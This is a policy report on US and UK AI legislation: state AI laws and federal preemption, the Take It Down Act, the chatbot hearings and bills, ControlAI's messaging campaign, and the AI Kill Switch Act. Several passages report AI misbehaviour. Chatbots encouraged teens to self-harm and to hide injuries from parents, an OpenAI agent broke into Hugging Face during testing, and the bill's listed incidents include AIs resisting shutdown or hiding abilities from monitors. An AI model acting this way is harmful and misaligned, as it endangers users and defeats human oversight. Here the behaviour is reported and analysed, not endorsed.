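These laws showed that people who wanted frontier AI regulated could turn to state legislatures as well as Congress. Lower institutional barriers explain the states' action better than smaller constituencies do, since California has 40 state senators for about 39 million residents, and each represents more people than a member of the US House does. Democrats controlled both chambers and the governor's office in each state, and neither state senate needs 60 percent of its members to end debate. Both governors still had a veto and used it as leverage. Newsom had rejected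 a stricter California bill, SB 1047, in 2024, and Hochul obtained changes to New York's bill before signing it. Neither law proves that constituent contact works, since lawmakers in both states also heard from researchers, advocacy groups and the companies.

A state law can affect users everywhere, because the safety plan a developer writes for California covers the same model it sells in Ohio. This is partly why state laws appeal to safety advocates. This reach also gave supporters of preemption a specific target. In June 2025 they were mostly warning about laws that states might pass, but by the end of the year they could point to two that had passed.

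### Later attempts at preemption

Supporters tried again almost at once. Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, promised after the Senate vote to keep working on preemption. On September 18, 2025, a House Judiciary subcommittee held a hearing called "AI at a Crossroads: A Nationwide Strategy or Californication?", at which Thierer testified. The title strongly suggested that the chair, California Republican Darrell Issa, preferred a nationwide strategy. There is no evidence that constituents had asked for the hearing, and its purpose ran against what most voters told pollsters they wanted.

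In November House Majority Leader Steve Scalise looked for a way to add preemption to the annual defence bill. Insurance Journal's *Dozens of State Attorneys General Urge Congress Not to Block AI Laws* (2025) reports that this time Trump publicly backed the effort. On November 25 a bipartisan group of 36 attorneys general wrote to congressional leaders to object, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban* (2025). In early December Republican leaders left preemption out of the bill without a floor vote.

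A YouGov survey during that fight found that 57 percent of voters opposed adding preemption to the defence bill and 19 percent supported it, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *New Poll Shows Americans Overwhelmingly Oppose Federal Preemption of State AI Regulations* (2025). Opponents outnumbered supporters 3 to 1, as in June. The question asked about "a military spending bill", so some respondents may have objected to using that bill rather than to preemption itself. Trump openly supported this second attempt and it still failed, which casts doubt on the idea that his silence alone explains the summer defeat.

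Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order on December 11, 2025, that directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered most burdensome. He also threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with laws on that list, much as Cruz had. The order called for a legislative proposal on preemption because a president cannot override a state law by executive order alone; that takes the Constitution, an act of Congress or a regulation based on one.

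In 2026 congressional supporters of a ban on state AI laws began offering federal rules in exchange for it. On June 4 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The freeze would cover state laws on AI development, and the largest developers would undergo audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A year earlier, in May 2025, Trahan had accused Republicans of giving technology companies "blanket immunity". House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and a safety group told Roll Call that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

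As of early December 2026, Congress has not passed a general preemption of state AI laws, and the main bills introduced that month would leave those laws in place. The dispute has moved partly into the courts. Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*, an unsigned overview from October, treats litigation over Colorado's law as the test case. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) has contested every federal move since the executive order.

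### Blocking a provision and passing a law

Supporters of a bill have to win at every stage, while its opponents usually need to win only once. Suppose that a bill needs five approvals, and that each has an 80 percent chance whatever happens at the others. The chance of getting all five is

$$0.8^5 \approx 0.33$$

so a bill that is the favourite at every stage still fails two times in three. Real stages are not independent, since a popular bill tends to do well at all of them, but the disadvantage remains.

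The moratorium fits this account only in part. Once the House had put it in a bill that Republicans were determined to pass, it would have become law unless senators removed it. Its opponents had to assemble a majority for an amendment, because they could not rely on 41 senators or on a chair to keep it off the schedule. That was harder than what the websites that stopped SOPA had to do. The defence bill is a better example of easy blocking, since leaders could stop preemption by leaving it out of the text.

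The opponents had another advantage over people trying to pass a law, because they did not have to agree on what should happen next. They ranged from labour unions to the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Blackburn wanted federal laws on children's safety and artists' likenesses, while Cantwell spoke of a national framework that would speed up American leadership in AI. "It's easy for all of us to agree on what we don't want," Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said in the institute's *Why the AI Moratorium's Defeat May Signal a New Political Era*. Seventeen months later, Congress has not passed a general federal law on AI, as it might have if the 99 votes had expressed a shared wish to regulate it.

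State laws partly reverse these positions. A company that dislikes SB 53 can no longer rely on Congress doing nothing. It needs a federal law that overrides it, which requires votes from members who may demand safety rules in return. The Obernolte–Trahan draft was an early offer of such a deal. Its reception suggests that many Democrats thought it offered too little, and they can wait for a better one as long as the states can enforce their laws.

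## Parents' testimony on deepfakes and chatbots

President Trump signed the Take It Down Act on May 19, 2025, six weeks before the Senate struck the moratorium on state AI laws. The act makes it a federal crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, including deepfakes (realistic fakes made with AI), and requires online platforms to remove such images when a victim reports them. The campaign for it began when a mother in Texas contacted her senator. In September 2025, three other parents told a Senate subcommittee that AI chatbots had pushed their children towards suicide or self-harm. Congress has not passed a law on chatbots, although a Senate committee approved a bill 22–0.

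### From a Texas high school to the president's desk

In October 2023 Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old in Aledo, Texas, learned that a schoolmate had used AI to turn innocent photos of her into fake nudes and was spreading them on Snapchat. Within a day, fake images of nine girls were going around the school. The Texas Tribune's *A Texas teen was the victim of fake AI nudes* (2025) reports that her mother, Anna McAdams, began contacting state legislators and Senator Ted Cruz's office in December. A state senator got in touch and worked with the family on a state bill. Cruz's office replied in April 2024 and later flew McAdams to Washington to discuss a federal bill.

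It is unclear why Cruz's office took up the case after four months. In January, deepfakes of the singer Taylor Swift had made the subject national news. Two Democrats, Senator Dick Durbin and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, were already promoting the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims sue. Cruz was also running for re-election that November. He calls Berry "the impetus for this bill", and the bill's requirements support that claim better than its timing does. Her images stayed on Snapchat for eight and a half months, until Cruz's staff contacted the company in June 2024, and the bill he introduced that month gives platforms 48 hours to remove such images.

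Berry and her mother joined Cruz on Capitol Hill for the bill's launch, which WTOP's *Teen says classmate's 'deepfakes' turned her photos into nudes* (2024) covered. Cruz then held a hearing in Dallas, although Democrats controlled the Senate and he was only the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Revenge Porn Victims, Experts Share Powerful Testimony During Hearing in Dallas*, the witnesses included Berry, McAdams, a lobbyist from RAINN, an organisation that fights sexual violence, and Francesca Mani, a New Jersey student whose classmates had also made deepfake nudes of her. All of them supported the bill. The bill was already written, so the hearing served to win support for it. It also gave Cruz favourable attention in his home state a few months before the election.

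The Senate passed the bill by unanimous consent on December 3, 2024, but the House did not vote on it. *Inside the First Major U.S. Bill Tackling AI Harms—and Deepfake Abuse* (Chow, 2025) describes an attempt to add it to a bipartisan spending deal later that month. The deal collapsed after Elon Musk and Donald Trump, for reasons unrelated to deepfakes, urged lawmakers to reject it, and the bill lapsed when that Congress ended.

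In January 2025 Cruz became chair of the Commerce Committee, and his office helped persuade technology companies to support the bill. The Senate passed it again in February without objection. In March Melania Trump hosted Berry, Mani and other victims at the Capitol, her first solo public appearance since returning as first lady. A Cruz spokesperson told Chow that the hardest part of passing such bills is getting floor time, and that the House moved quickly because of the first lady.

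The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the bill 49–1 on April 8. Democrats offered five amendments, including one to reinstate two Federal Trade Commission members whom Trump had dismissed, according to Broadband Breakfast's *TAKE IT DOWN Act Passes House Commerce, But Not Without a Fight* (2025). The committee's chair, Brett Guthrie, wanted to keep the Senate's text so the House could vote soon after Easter, as Privacy Daily's *House Commerce Committee Passes Take It Down Act 49-1* (2025) reports. The House passed the bill 409–2 on April 28, about 16 months after McAdams first contacted Cruz's office.

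### What the law requires and what its critics fear

The law makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, whether the image is real or a deepfake. If the victim is an adult, prosecutors must also show that the publisher meant to cause harm or did cause it, and that the image was not a matter of public concern. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor. Threatening to publish is also a crime.

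The second part gave websites and apps that mainly host their users' material until May 19, 2026, to set up a way for victims to report images. A platform must remove an image within 48 hours of receiving a valid report and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The FTC enforces this duty.

The removal rule drew most of the free-speech objections. Platforms are protected from lawsuits if they remove a lawful image in good faith, but they risk action by the FTC if they wrongly leave an image up. Their safest course is therefore to remove anything someone reports, and the law gives the person who posted it no right of appeal. In February 2025, 12 organisations warned the Senate that this could suppress lawful speech. Critics also feared that Trump could use his influence over the FTC against opponents. The two Republicans who voted no, Thomas Massie and Eric Burlison, warned of censorship.

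Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that lobbies on AI policy, replied in a memo (ARI, 2025) that the images have little or no expressive value and that the law is narrow enough to satisfy the First Amendment. This is a better defence of the criminal part than of the removal rule. The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) notes that the highest courts of six states have upheld similar criminal laws, but that those laws mostly lacked a removal requirement. It also points out that the criminal part names "digital forgeries" separately from "intimate visual depictions", while the removal part mentions only the latter. A court could conclude that platforms need not remove deepfakes, the kind of image that led to the bill, although the paper also gives reasons for the opposite reading.

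The law punishes people who publish images and regulates the sites that host them, but it puts no duty on the companies that make image-generating AI.

### The chatbot hearing of September 16, 2025

The parents who testified about chatbots reached Congress differently, after lawsuits and press reports had made their stories public. Megan Garcia of Florida sued Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play characters, after her 14-year-old son Sewell died by suicide. Her case encouraged a Texas mother, who testified as Jane Doe, to sue the company over her son's self-harm. Matthew Raine of California and his wife sued OpenAI after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide in April 2025. Josh Hawley called the hearing after reports of such deaths, according to Axios' *Grieving parents press Congress to act on AI chatbots* (2025).

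Hawley chaired the Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on crime and counterterrorism, so he could schedule the hearing himself. He was already investigating Meta's chatbots, and two Meta whistleblowers had testified to the subcommittee the week before. None of the three parents lived in his state, Missouri. *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025), the Senate Judiciary Committee's official record, lists seven senators as present, none representing Texas, Florida or California. Strictly speaking, the parents' testimony was therefore not constituent contact. McAdams had asked her own senator for help, while these parents brought national attention to a chairman who was already interested.

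The parents could support their accounts with saved conversations. Raine testified that ChatGPT had mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam had. Garcia described a chatbot that presented itself as a romantic partner and a licensed therapist. Hawley displayed posters with excerpts from the chatbot's conversations with Doe's son. In one excerpt, the chatbot discouraged him from showing his injuries to his parents.

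Witnesses from two organisations added broader evidence to the testimony of three families. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, which had campaigned against the moratorium, said its polling showed that three in four teenagers had used AI companions, chatbots designed to act like a friend or partner. Only 37 percent of parents knew that their children used AI. Mitch Prinstein of the American Psychological Association explained why adolescents are especially sensitive to flattering feedback. Their testimony made it harder to dismiss the deaths as isolated cases, though the polling measured use rather than harm.

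No company testified. Hawley said he had invited Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, or a representative, and he used their absence to accuse the industry of avoiding accountability. The companies' absence made the hearing more dramatic but left nobody to question the families' claim in court that the chatbots had caused the deaths. Character.AI expressed sympathy afterwards and said it had given senators information earlier in the year.

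Hawley gained more than publicity from the hearing. Two days later he demanded documents from Character.AI, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Snap, citing the parents' testimony in his letters, according to *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (Senator Hawley's office, 2025). He also gained Democratic allies. Durbin, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, told the hearing that child safety was one of the few issues on which the whole committee agreed, and he attributed this to people coming in to describe their own families' tragedies. His remarks may have been partly a courtesy to the grieving parents in front of him, but they fit congressional aides' reports that they give personal messages more weight than form letters.

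Companies responded sooner than Congress. Just before the hearing, OpenAI announced that it was developing a version of ChatGPT for teenagers and would use technology to estimate users' ages. The hearing may have influenced the timing, but OpenAI also faced the Raines' lawsuit and an FTC inquiry into chatbots.

### How far the chatbot bills have got

In October 2025 Hawley introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors and require chatbots to verify users' ages. Chatbots would also have to disclose that they are not human and have no professional licence. A company could face criminal penalties if its chatbot engaged in sexual conduct with minors or encouraged them to harm themselves.

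Cruz and the Democrat Brian Schatz introduced a milder alternative, the CHATBOT Act, in April 2026. It would require companies to offer "family accounts" that let parents control their children's use of chatbots. OpenAI welcomed that approach, according to Axios' *Grieving parents push Congress to crack down on AI chatbots* (2026). Just before the GUARD Act's markup, the Raines, Garcia and another mother wrote to the leaders of the Judiciary and Commerce committees, criticising proposals with only the "bare minimum safeguards Big Tech is willing to support". Hundreds of other people signed the letter. These senators had the most control over which bill moved next, but the letter can't have prompted the markup, which was already scheduled.

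The Judiciary Committee approved the GUARD Act on April 30 while the parents watched. Medill, Northwestern University's journalism school, reported the vote as 22–0. The committee has 22 seats, so Cruz apparently voted for the bill days after introducing its rival. Senators risk little by voting for a bill in committee if leaders may never bring it to the floor. Katie Britt of Alabama, one of the bill's lead sponsors, asked leaders in both parties for a quick floor vote, but PYMNTS's *Unanimous Senate Judiciary Committee Advances GUARD Act* (2026) reported on May 4 that they had not scheduled one. There is no sign of a floor vote since. In mid-November, Mollenkamp's *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (2026) did not list the GUARD Act among the measures that senators and campaigners hoped to pass before the end of the session.

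Cruz's committee approved a package of four bills on August 5. Birnbaum (2026), in *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate*, reports that the package included family accounts for chatbots. It also included the Kids Online Safety Act, which would require social media companies to take reasonable care to prevent harm to minors. The House had passed its own package in June without that duty of care, and Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* notes that several senators called the House version "toothless". Senators introduced two more bipartisan chatbot bills over the summer, one from John Curtis and Adam Schiff and the other from Andy Kim and Jon Husted.

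| Bill | Main provision | Latest step on record |
|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act | Crime to publish intimate images without consent; removal within 48 hours | Law since May 19, 2025 |
| DEFIANCE Act | Victims of sexual deepfakes can sue | Passed the Senate in January 2026; the House had not taken it up by November 17 |
| GUARD Act | No AI companions for minors; age checks | Senate Judiciary Committee, April 30, 2026 |
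| Senate Commerce package | Family accounts for chatbots; duty of care for social media | Senate Commerce Committee, August 5, 2026 |
| House children's package | Online safety and privacy rules without a duty of care | Passed the House on June 29, 2026 |
| Curtis–Schiff bill (SAFE KIDS Act) | Safety and privacy rules for chatbots | Introduced in June 2026 |
| Kim–Husted bill | Parental safeguards; no romantic chatbots for minors | Introduced by July 30, 2026 |
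| Hawley–Durbin arbitration bill | Families can go to court over online harm to minors | Introduced on November 16, 2026 |

The arbitration bill addresses a complaint Doe made in testimony 14 months earlier, that Character.AI had forced her family into private arbitration over a contract that capped its liability at $100. Hawley and Durbin introduced the bill the day before a hearing about children on the gaming platform Roblox, so Doe's testimony was at most one influence. Their separate bill to let victims of child sexual exploitation sue platforms is in a proposed amendment to the Senate's annual defence bill. Any of these bills that does not pass by early January 2027 will lapse.

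### What the Take It Down Act had that the others lacked

The main stalled bills also had victims willing to speak publicly, so their testimony can't explain why some bills stalled and others didn't. Parents who had lost children supported the GUARD Act, and Paris Hilton joined other campaigners at the Capitol in November to press the House on the DEFIANCE Act. Their stories may have helped both bills advance, but the GUARD Act has apparently not had a floor vote in the Senate, and by mid-November the DEFIANCE Act had not had one in the House.

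The Take It Down Act also had a narrow aim. It requires platforms to act on reports of particular images, so Congress did not have to decide how anyone should design an AI system. The GUARD Act would affect everyone who uses a chatbot, because a company can't identify minors without also checking adults. Civil liberties and privacy groups object that its language is too broad, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*. A narrow aim does not guarantee passage, however. The DEFIANCE Act covers much the same abuse as the Take It Down Act and has passed the Senate, but the House has not passed it.

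The Take It Down Act had unusually broad company support. More than 120 organisations endorsed it, including Meta, Google, Snap, TikTok and X, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sens. Cruz and Klobuchar’s Bipartisan TAKE IT DOWN Act Clears House Committee*. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, an AI advocacy group that supported the bill, told Chow that companies accepted it partly because it left Section 230 alone. AI companies could face criminal penalties under the GUARD Act, and social media companies could face legal claims under the duty of care. Blumenthal blames lobbying by large technology companies for the House's failure to pass an earlier Kids Online Safety Act, which the Senate had approved 91–3. Congress has not passed the family accounts proposal either, despite OpenAI's approval.

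A company can also support a bill in public while working to weaken it. In *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, McQue (2026) describes technology companies trying to write state chatbot rules that exempt some of their key products. The number of endorsements is therefore a poor guide to how much difference a bill would make.

The clearest difference is support from the White House and House leaders. In 2024 the Take It Down Act had the same victims behind it and the same basic duties as in 2025, and it passed the Senate, but the House never voted on it. In 2025 the first lady campaigned for it, the president promised Congress he would sign it, and the House passed it within two months. The comparison isn't perfect, since the first attempt ran out of time in December and Cruz gained a chairmanship and more company support in between. Even so, it suggests that the families' campaign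 succeeded in the House once someone with influence over its Republican leaders made the bill a priority. No comparable White House push is evident for the GUARD Act or the DEFIANCE Act.

### Children's safety and frontier AI

People who worry mainly about catastrophic risks disagree about whether child safety helps their cause. One reason to think it does is that the parents asked for some of the same measures. Doe called for safety testing and outside certification before AI products reach children. Raine accused OpenAI of squeezing months of safety testing for GPT-4o, the model his son used, into one week to beat competitors. Testing before release and commercial pressure to cut it short are also central to the debate about frontier models.

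Some senators have themselves connected children's safety to broader oversight of AI models. In December 2025, Britt, Schatz and two colleagues wrote to eight AI companies about chatbots that had encouraged children to harm themselves. *U.S. Senators Katie Britt, Brian Schatz, Colleagues Press AI Companies* (2025), from Senator Britt's office, quotes their argument that companies which struggle with "relatively well-understood risks" may be unable to manage "more complex risks". The senators asked for timely disclosures about new models, which would help outside evaluators assess dangers to adults too. The letter is not binding, but it came from two Republicans and two Democrats.

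There is also some evidence that concern about chatbots has displaced work on broader AI legislation. At the September hearing, Blumenthal said that his and Hawley's framework for AI might cover chatbots, but that what the parents described "demands action on its own as a separate issue". Hawley's subcommittee spent much of the following year on online harms to children. The GUARD Act has cleared a committee, while the licensing system the two senators proposed in 2023 has made no comparable progress. A member who votes for a chatbot bill can also tell voters that Congress is acting on AI, although family accounts and age checks would not stop a model from helping someone build a weapon.

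However, the licensing plan had stalled long before the parents testified, so their testimony did not displace it. Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill on federal testing of the most advanced models less than two weeks after the hearing, which suggests they did not see the two subjects as alternatives. The GUARD Act has also apparently taken no floor time that a frontier AI bill could have used.

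The larger risk for advocates of frontier AI rules is a deal that combines new rules for chatbots with preemption of state laws such as SB 53. Members of Congress could accept such a deal because protecting children is popular in both parties. The failed Cruz–Blackburn deal, which would have exempted some child safety laws from preemption, came close to this.

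## A campaign of constituent messages about superintelligence

Unlike the parents who testified about chatbots, who could describe what had already happened to their children, people who fear superintelligence have to warn legislators about systems that nobody has built yet. ControlAI, a nonprofit founded in October 2023, believes such systems could cause human extinction and wants an international ban on building them. Its staff brief legislators, and its website helps constituents write to them.

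ControlAI says its supporters had sent more than 195,000 messages to US officials by June 2026. In July two members of the House introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which the group endorsed. But the messages made up a very small share of congressional mail, and both sponsors had already taken an interest in AI risk. There is better evidence that ControlAI's briefings influenced legislators in Britain and Canada, although most of it comes from the campaign or its allies.

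### How the campaign works

In April 2026, Miotti, Amadori and Alfour wrote a plan for ControlAI, *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* (ASI is artificial superintelligence). It compares the group's method to a sales funnel. Staff write to legislators they have never met, brief those who agree to a meeting, and end by asking them to sign a public statement. Later they ask the signatories to speak out, and then to help obtain a debate, an amendment or a bill. The group counts how many legislators reach each step. A speech counts only if it refers to AI extinction risk or to preventing superintelligence. The group considers it a failure if staff spend time promoting other issues, such as job losses.

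ControlAI also advertises online and works with video makers to reach the public. Americans who enter their address on its *Mail your Congress Members* tool get a letter that ControlAI will send by post to their members of Congress. The Future of Life Institute's *Contact your Legislators* does much the same with electronic messages, which people can edit before sending. These tools make writing easy, but aides give less weight to letters with similar wording. Some appeals also direct people to the wrong offices. In June 2025, one online call to action against the moratorium on state AI laws told people to phone senators on the Budget Committee even if they lived in another state. Congressional staff generally set aside calls from out of state.

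In April 2026, ControlAI's mailing list had 180,000 subscribers, and about 2 percent of them, or 3,600 people, acted when asked. Roughly three quarters of subscribers are American, according to lgonza, who co-wrote an evaluation of the campaign and belongs to an allied volunteer group. Each appeal would therefore produce about 2,700 American contacts, or about six per House district on average. Miotti and colleagues estimate that $50 million a year would bring them 2 million supporters. If all of them lived in the United States and 2 percent still responded, the average House member would hear from about 90 constituents per appeal.

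ControlAI is also setting up volunteer groups whose members will brief their own representatives, according to Amadori. This may work better than sending letters, because constituents can get meetings more easily than other people and letters can be mistaken for form emails.

### What 195,000 messages amount to

The campaign's published totals cover different dates and countries.

| By | Total | Country |
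|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | More than 160,000 messages from more than 30,000 people | US and UK |
| January 2026 | More than 110 lawmakers supporting the campaign | UK |
| March 2026 | More than 90 congressional offices briefed | US |
| April 2026 | More than 200,000 messages | Mostly US |
| June 2026 | More than 195,000 messages | US |

The January and March figures come from ControlAI (2026), the April figure from Miotti and colleagues, and the June figure from ControlAI's account of its US work. The June total is lower than the April one, probably because it leaves out more than 10,000 emails to British politicians. Nobody outside the campaign appears to have checked these numbers.

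Congress has 535 voting members. Suppose that all 195,000 messages went to them in equal shares over the year to June 2026. Then

$$\frac{195{,}000 \text{ messages}}{535 \text{ members}} \approx 364 \text{ per member}, \qquad \frac{364}{52 \text{ weeks}} = 7 \text{ per week}$$

In 2013 a typical office received 1,000 to 1,500 messages a week, so seven a week would have been 0.5 to 0.7 percent of its mail. The real share is probably smaller. Congressional mail has probably grown since 2013, and some of the messages may have gone to state officials, since ControlAI says only that they went to "elected officials".

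The messages are also unlikely to have been spread equally among members. If everyone wrote to one representative and two senators, the average House member received about 150 messages and the average senator about 1,300, with California's senators receiving far more than Wyoming's. The number of people is a better guide to pressure than the number of messages, because by January the average participant had sent more than five. Even if none of them were British, 30,000 people would average only 69 per House district. That is still more than the few dozen personal messages that many aides say could get an undecided office to consider a request, but these were mostly letters from a website, arriving over many months.

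In their letters, ControlAI's supporters urged members of Congress to back legislation prohibiting superintelligence, which was hard to do because apparently no such bill existed in Congress until September 2026. Before then, an office could record the concern but could not reply that the member had cosponsored a bill.

### Signatures and debates in Britain

ControlAI has had its clearest success in Britain. By May 5, 2026, 125 politicians had signed its statement, 93 of them in the UK Parliament and 32 in the devolved legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Fortune (2026) reported more than 125 signatories at the end of July, so recruitment may have slowed after the first year.

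The House of Lords held two debates on superintelligence in January 2026. In March the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment, drafted with ControlAI's help, to a cybersecurity bill. The amendment would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI models in an emergency, but the House of Commons had not considered it by early May. Around the start of September, Sobel introduced a bill written by ControlAI that would make developing superintelligence a crime and require the government to seek a global ban. Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that private members' bills like his very rarely become law, because they get little parliamentary time and usually lack government support.

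Legislators can take all of these steps without the government's agreement. The government has said that existing rules are sufficient, according to Digital Watch's *UK lawmakers push for binding rules on advanced AI*. lgonza counts at least 530 meetings between ministers and the AI industry or its supporters from late 2024 to late 2025, compared with about one for ControlAI. The comparison is uneven because ControlAI mostly approaches legislators outside the government. But the British government controls most of the parliamentary timetable, so the industry has been meeting with the people who decide which bills get time.

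In Britain, briefings appear to have won signatures at a much higher rate than emails, though the comparison is rough. About half of the politicians who had not already supported the campaign signed after a meeting. lgonza credits the 10,000 or more constituent emails with five to ten of the 125 signatures, or roughly one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. Constituents sent many of the emails in the second half of 2025, after recruitment had begun.

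This comparison probably exaggerates the advantage of briefings. Politicians who accept a meeting are likely to be more sympathetic than those who refuse, and an email from a constituent may persuade some politicians to accept. On its website, ControlAI attributes its British support "in part" to thousands of messages. If about half of the 160 or more meetings led to a signature, they would account for around 80 of the 125 signatures, leaving dozens from politicians who signed without a meeting or had decided before it began. The campaign could test the effect of messages by randomly choosing which politicians hear from constituents before its staff ask for a meeting.

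### Hearings in Canada

In Canada, one ControlAI employee with no previous policy experience briefed 89 lawmakers in about six months. Parliament then held several hearings on the risks of advanced AI. Three people from ControlAI testified, along with Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler and others worried about human extinction. The campaign's message totals cover only the United States and Britain, so constituent mail probably played little part in these hearings.

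ControlAI says its briefings led to the hearings. Its staff were among the witnesses, which supports the claim that it influenced the hearings, but the committees might have taken up the subject anyway. US senators had called hearings on AI three years earlier without any comparable campaign, and by 2026 the technology was much more prominent.

### A comparison with other British campaigns

lgonza and a co-author compared ControlAI with eight British campaigns, chosen to cover a range of methods and sizes. They conclude that it recruited politicians unusually fast for its staff. Dividing their totals by their estimates of time and staff gives the rates below for ControlAI and four campaigns that recruited legislators.

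| Campaign | Politicians recruited | Per year | Per year for each full-time parliamentary advocate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI, on superintelligence | 125 | 94 | 31 |
| People's Pledge, for a referendum on EU membership | 87 | 87 | 17–29 |
| The Big Ask, for a climate law | 412 | 118 | 6–12 |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill | 246 | 45 | 22–45 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group, against net zero policies | About 50 | 17 | 8–33 |

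ControlAI does well in this comparison, but it isn't clearly the most efficient. Its 31 recruits per advocate fall within the ranges for Zero Hour and the Net Zero Scrutiny Group. The other four campaigns' totals include only the UK Parliament, and counting only ControlAI's 93 signatories there would lower its rates to about 70 a year and 23 per advocate. But ControlAI started without contacts in Parliament and raised a subject that few politicians had considered, while climate change and Europe were already familiar.

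The evaluators disclose a conflict of interest. They belong to the Torchbearer Community, which some ControlAI staff helped to found, and ControlAI commented on their draft. They also acknowledge that signatures can mean very different things. Most of the Big Ask's 412 politicians had signed a parliamentary motion, which is easy for an MP to do, whereas ControlAI asks politicians to take a public position on an unfamiliar danger. The evaluators also cannot say how many signatories would have become concerned about AI anyway.

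The Big Ask used far more staff for each signature, but Parliament passed the law it wanted, the Climate Change Act 2008. Around 200,000 people had written to their MPs, and more than 100 organisations had joined the campaign. One success doesn't prove that the letters caused the law to pass, especially as many politicians already accepted the need to act on climate change. But it gives some reason to think that constituent messages matter more when a campaign moves from collecting individual supporters to trying to pass a law.

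### The AI Kill Switch Act

ControlAI reports much less progress in the United States. By spring 2026, with little more than one full-time person, it had met 18 members of Congress and briefed staff in more than 90 offices. Its main US totals are for briefings and messages, not for members who have endorsed a ban.

On July 23, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced H.R. 9917, the legislation closest to the campaign's concerns that month. The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would apply to AI systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million. It would cover companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security would have 90 days to write rules requiring those companies to be able to cut off users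 or shut the system down.

Companies would have to report four kinds of incident within 15 days. The first three are an AI system resisting a lawful shutdown instruction, hiding an ability or action from the people monitoring it, and pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The fourth is unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. After consulting the Commerce Department and the Director of National Intelligence, Homeland Security could order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown. A company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, but it would have to obey in the meantime. Fines could reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions.

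The bill would let the department shut down a system only after determining that an incident had occurred, not simply because the system looked dangerous. Incidents during structured testing do not count. On July 21 OpenAI had disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during an internal evaluation. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) suggests that the bill might not cover that breach because it began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. The department could argue that a test is no longer controlled once the system escapes, but a court might have to decide.

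ControlAI's role in the bill is easier to establish after its introduction than before. *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, quotes the group's US director, Connor Leahy, calling the bill "a great step in the right direction." It also lists support from Americans for Responsible Innovation and other groups. ControlAI then supplied the text for 5 Calls' *Support the AI Kill Switch Act*, a script for people phoning Congress. The script gives callers the bill number and has them ask their member to cosponsor it. But the accompanying description says the bill would require testing before deployment, which is not in the text Lieu published, so an aide who knows the bill could reasonably doubt how much the caller knows about it.

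There is no evidence that constituent messages led Lieu or Moran to write the bill. Lieu had signed a public statement on AI extinction risk in May 2023, months before ControlAI existed. Moran had introduced a bill in June 2026 requiring companies to report AI safety incidents, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). Lieu's announcement cited the AI Policy Institute's poll on an off switch but no letters or calls from constituents.

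The Hugging Face breach does not explain the drafting either. The published text is dated July 13, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure. The breach probably brought the bill more attention, and in August Lieu cited unauthorised hacks by AI models as the reason to pass it that year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). ControlAI's briefings could have helped spread the idea, since the British amendment of March proposed a similar power. But California's vetoed SB 1047 would already have required developers to be able to shut down their models.

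At the end of November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends. On November 18, House Democrats elected him caucus chair, the fourth-ranking post in a party that will soon control the House. If he has to introduce the bill again, his influence over the agenda will probably help it more than another few hundred letters to each member.

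### A ban or more modest rules?

Miotti and colleagues argue that campaigners should ask openly for a ban. Governments would have to give up economic and military advantages to stop superintelligence, so they will be tempted to adopt half-measures unless voters and officials understand why the danger calls for more. They also say that experts disagree about how to build superintelligence safely, but can agree that it won't kill anyone if nobody builds it. People who hold this view don't think a kill switch is enough. Sobel, who introduced ControlAI's British bill, told Parliament that superintelligence might be able to resist attempts to shut it down.

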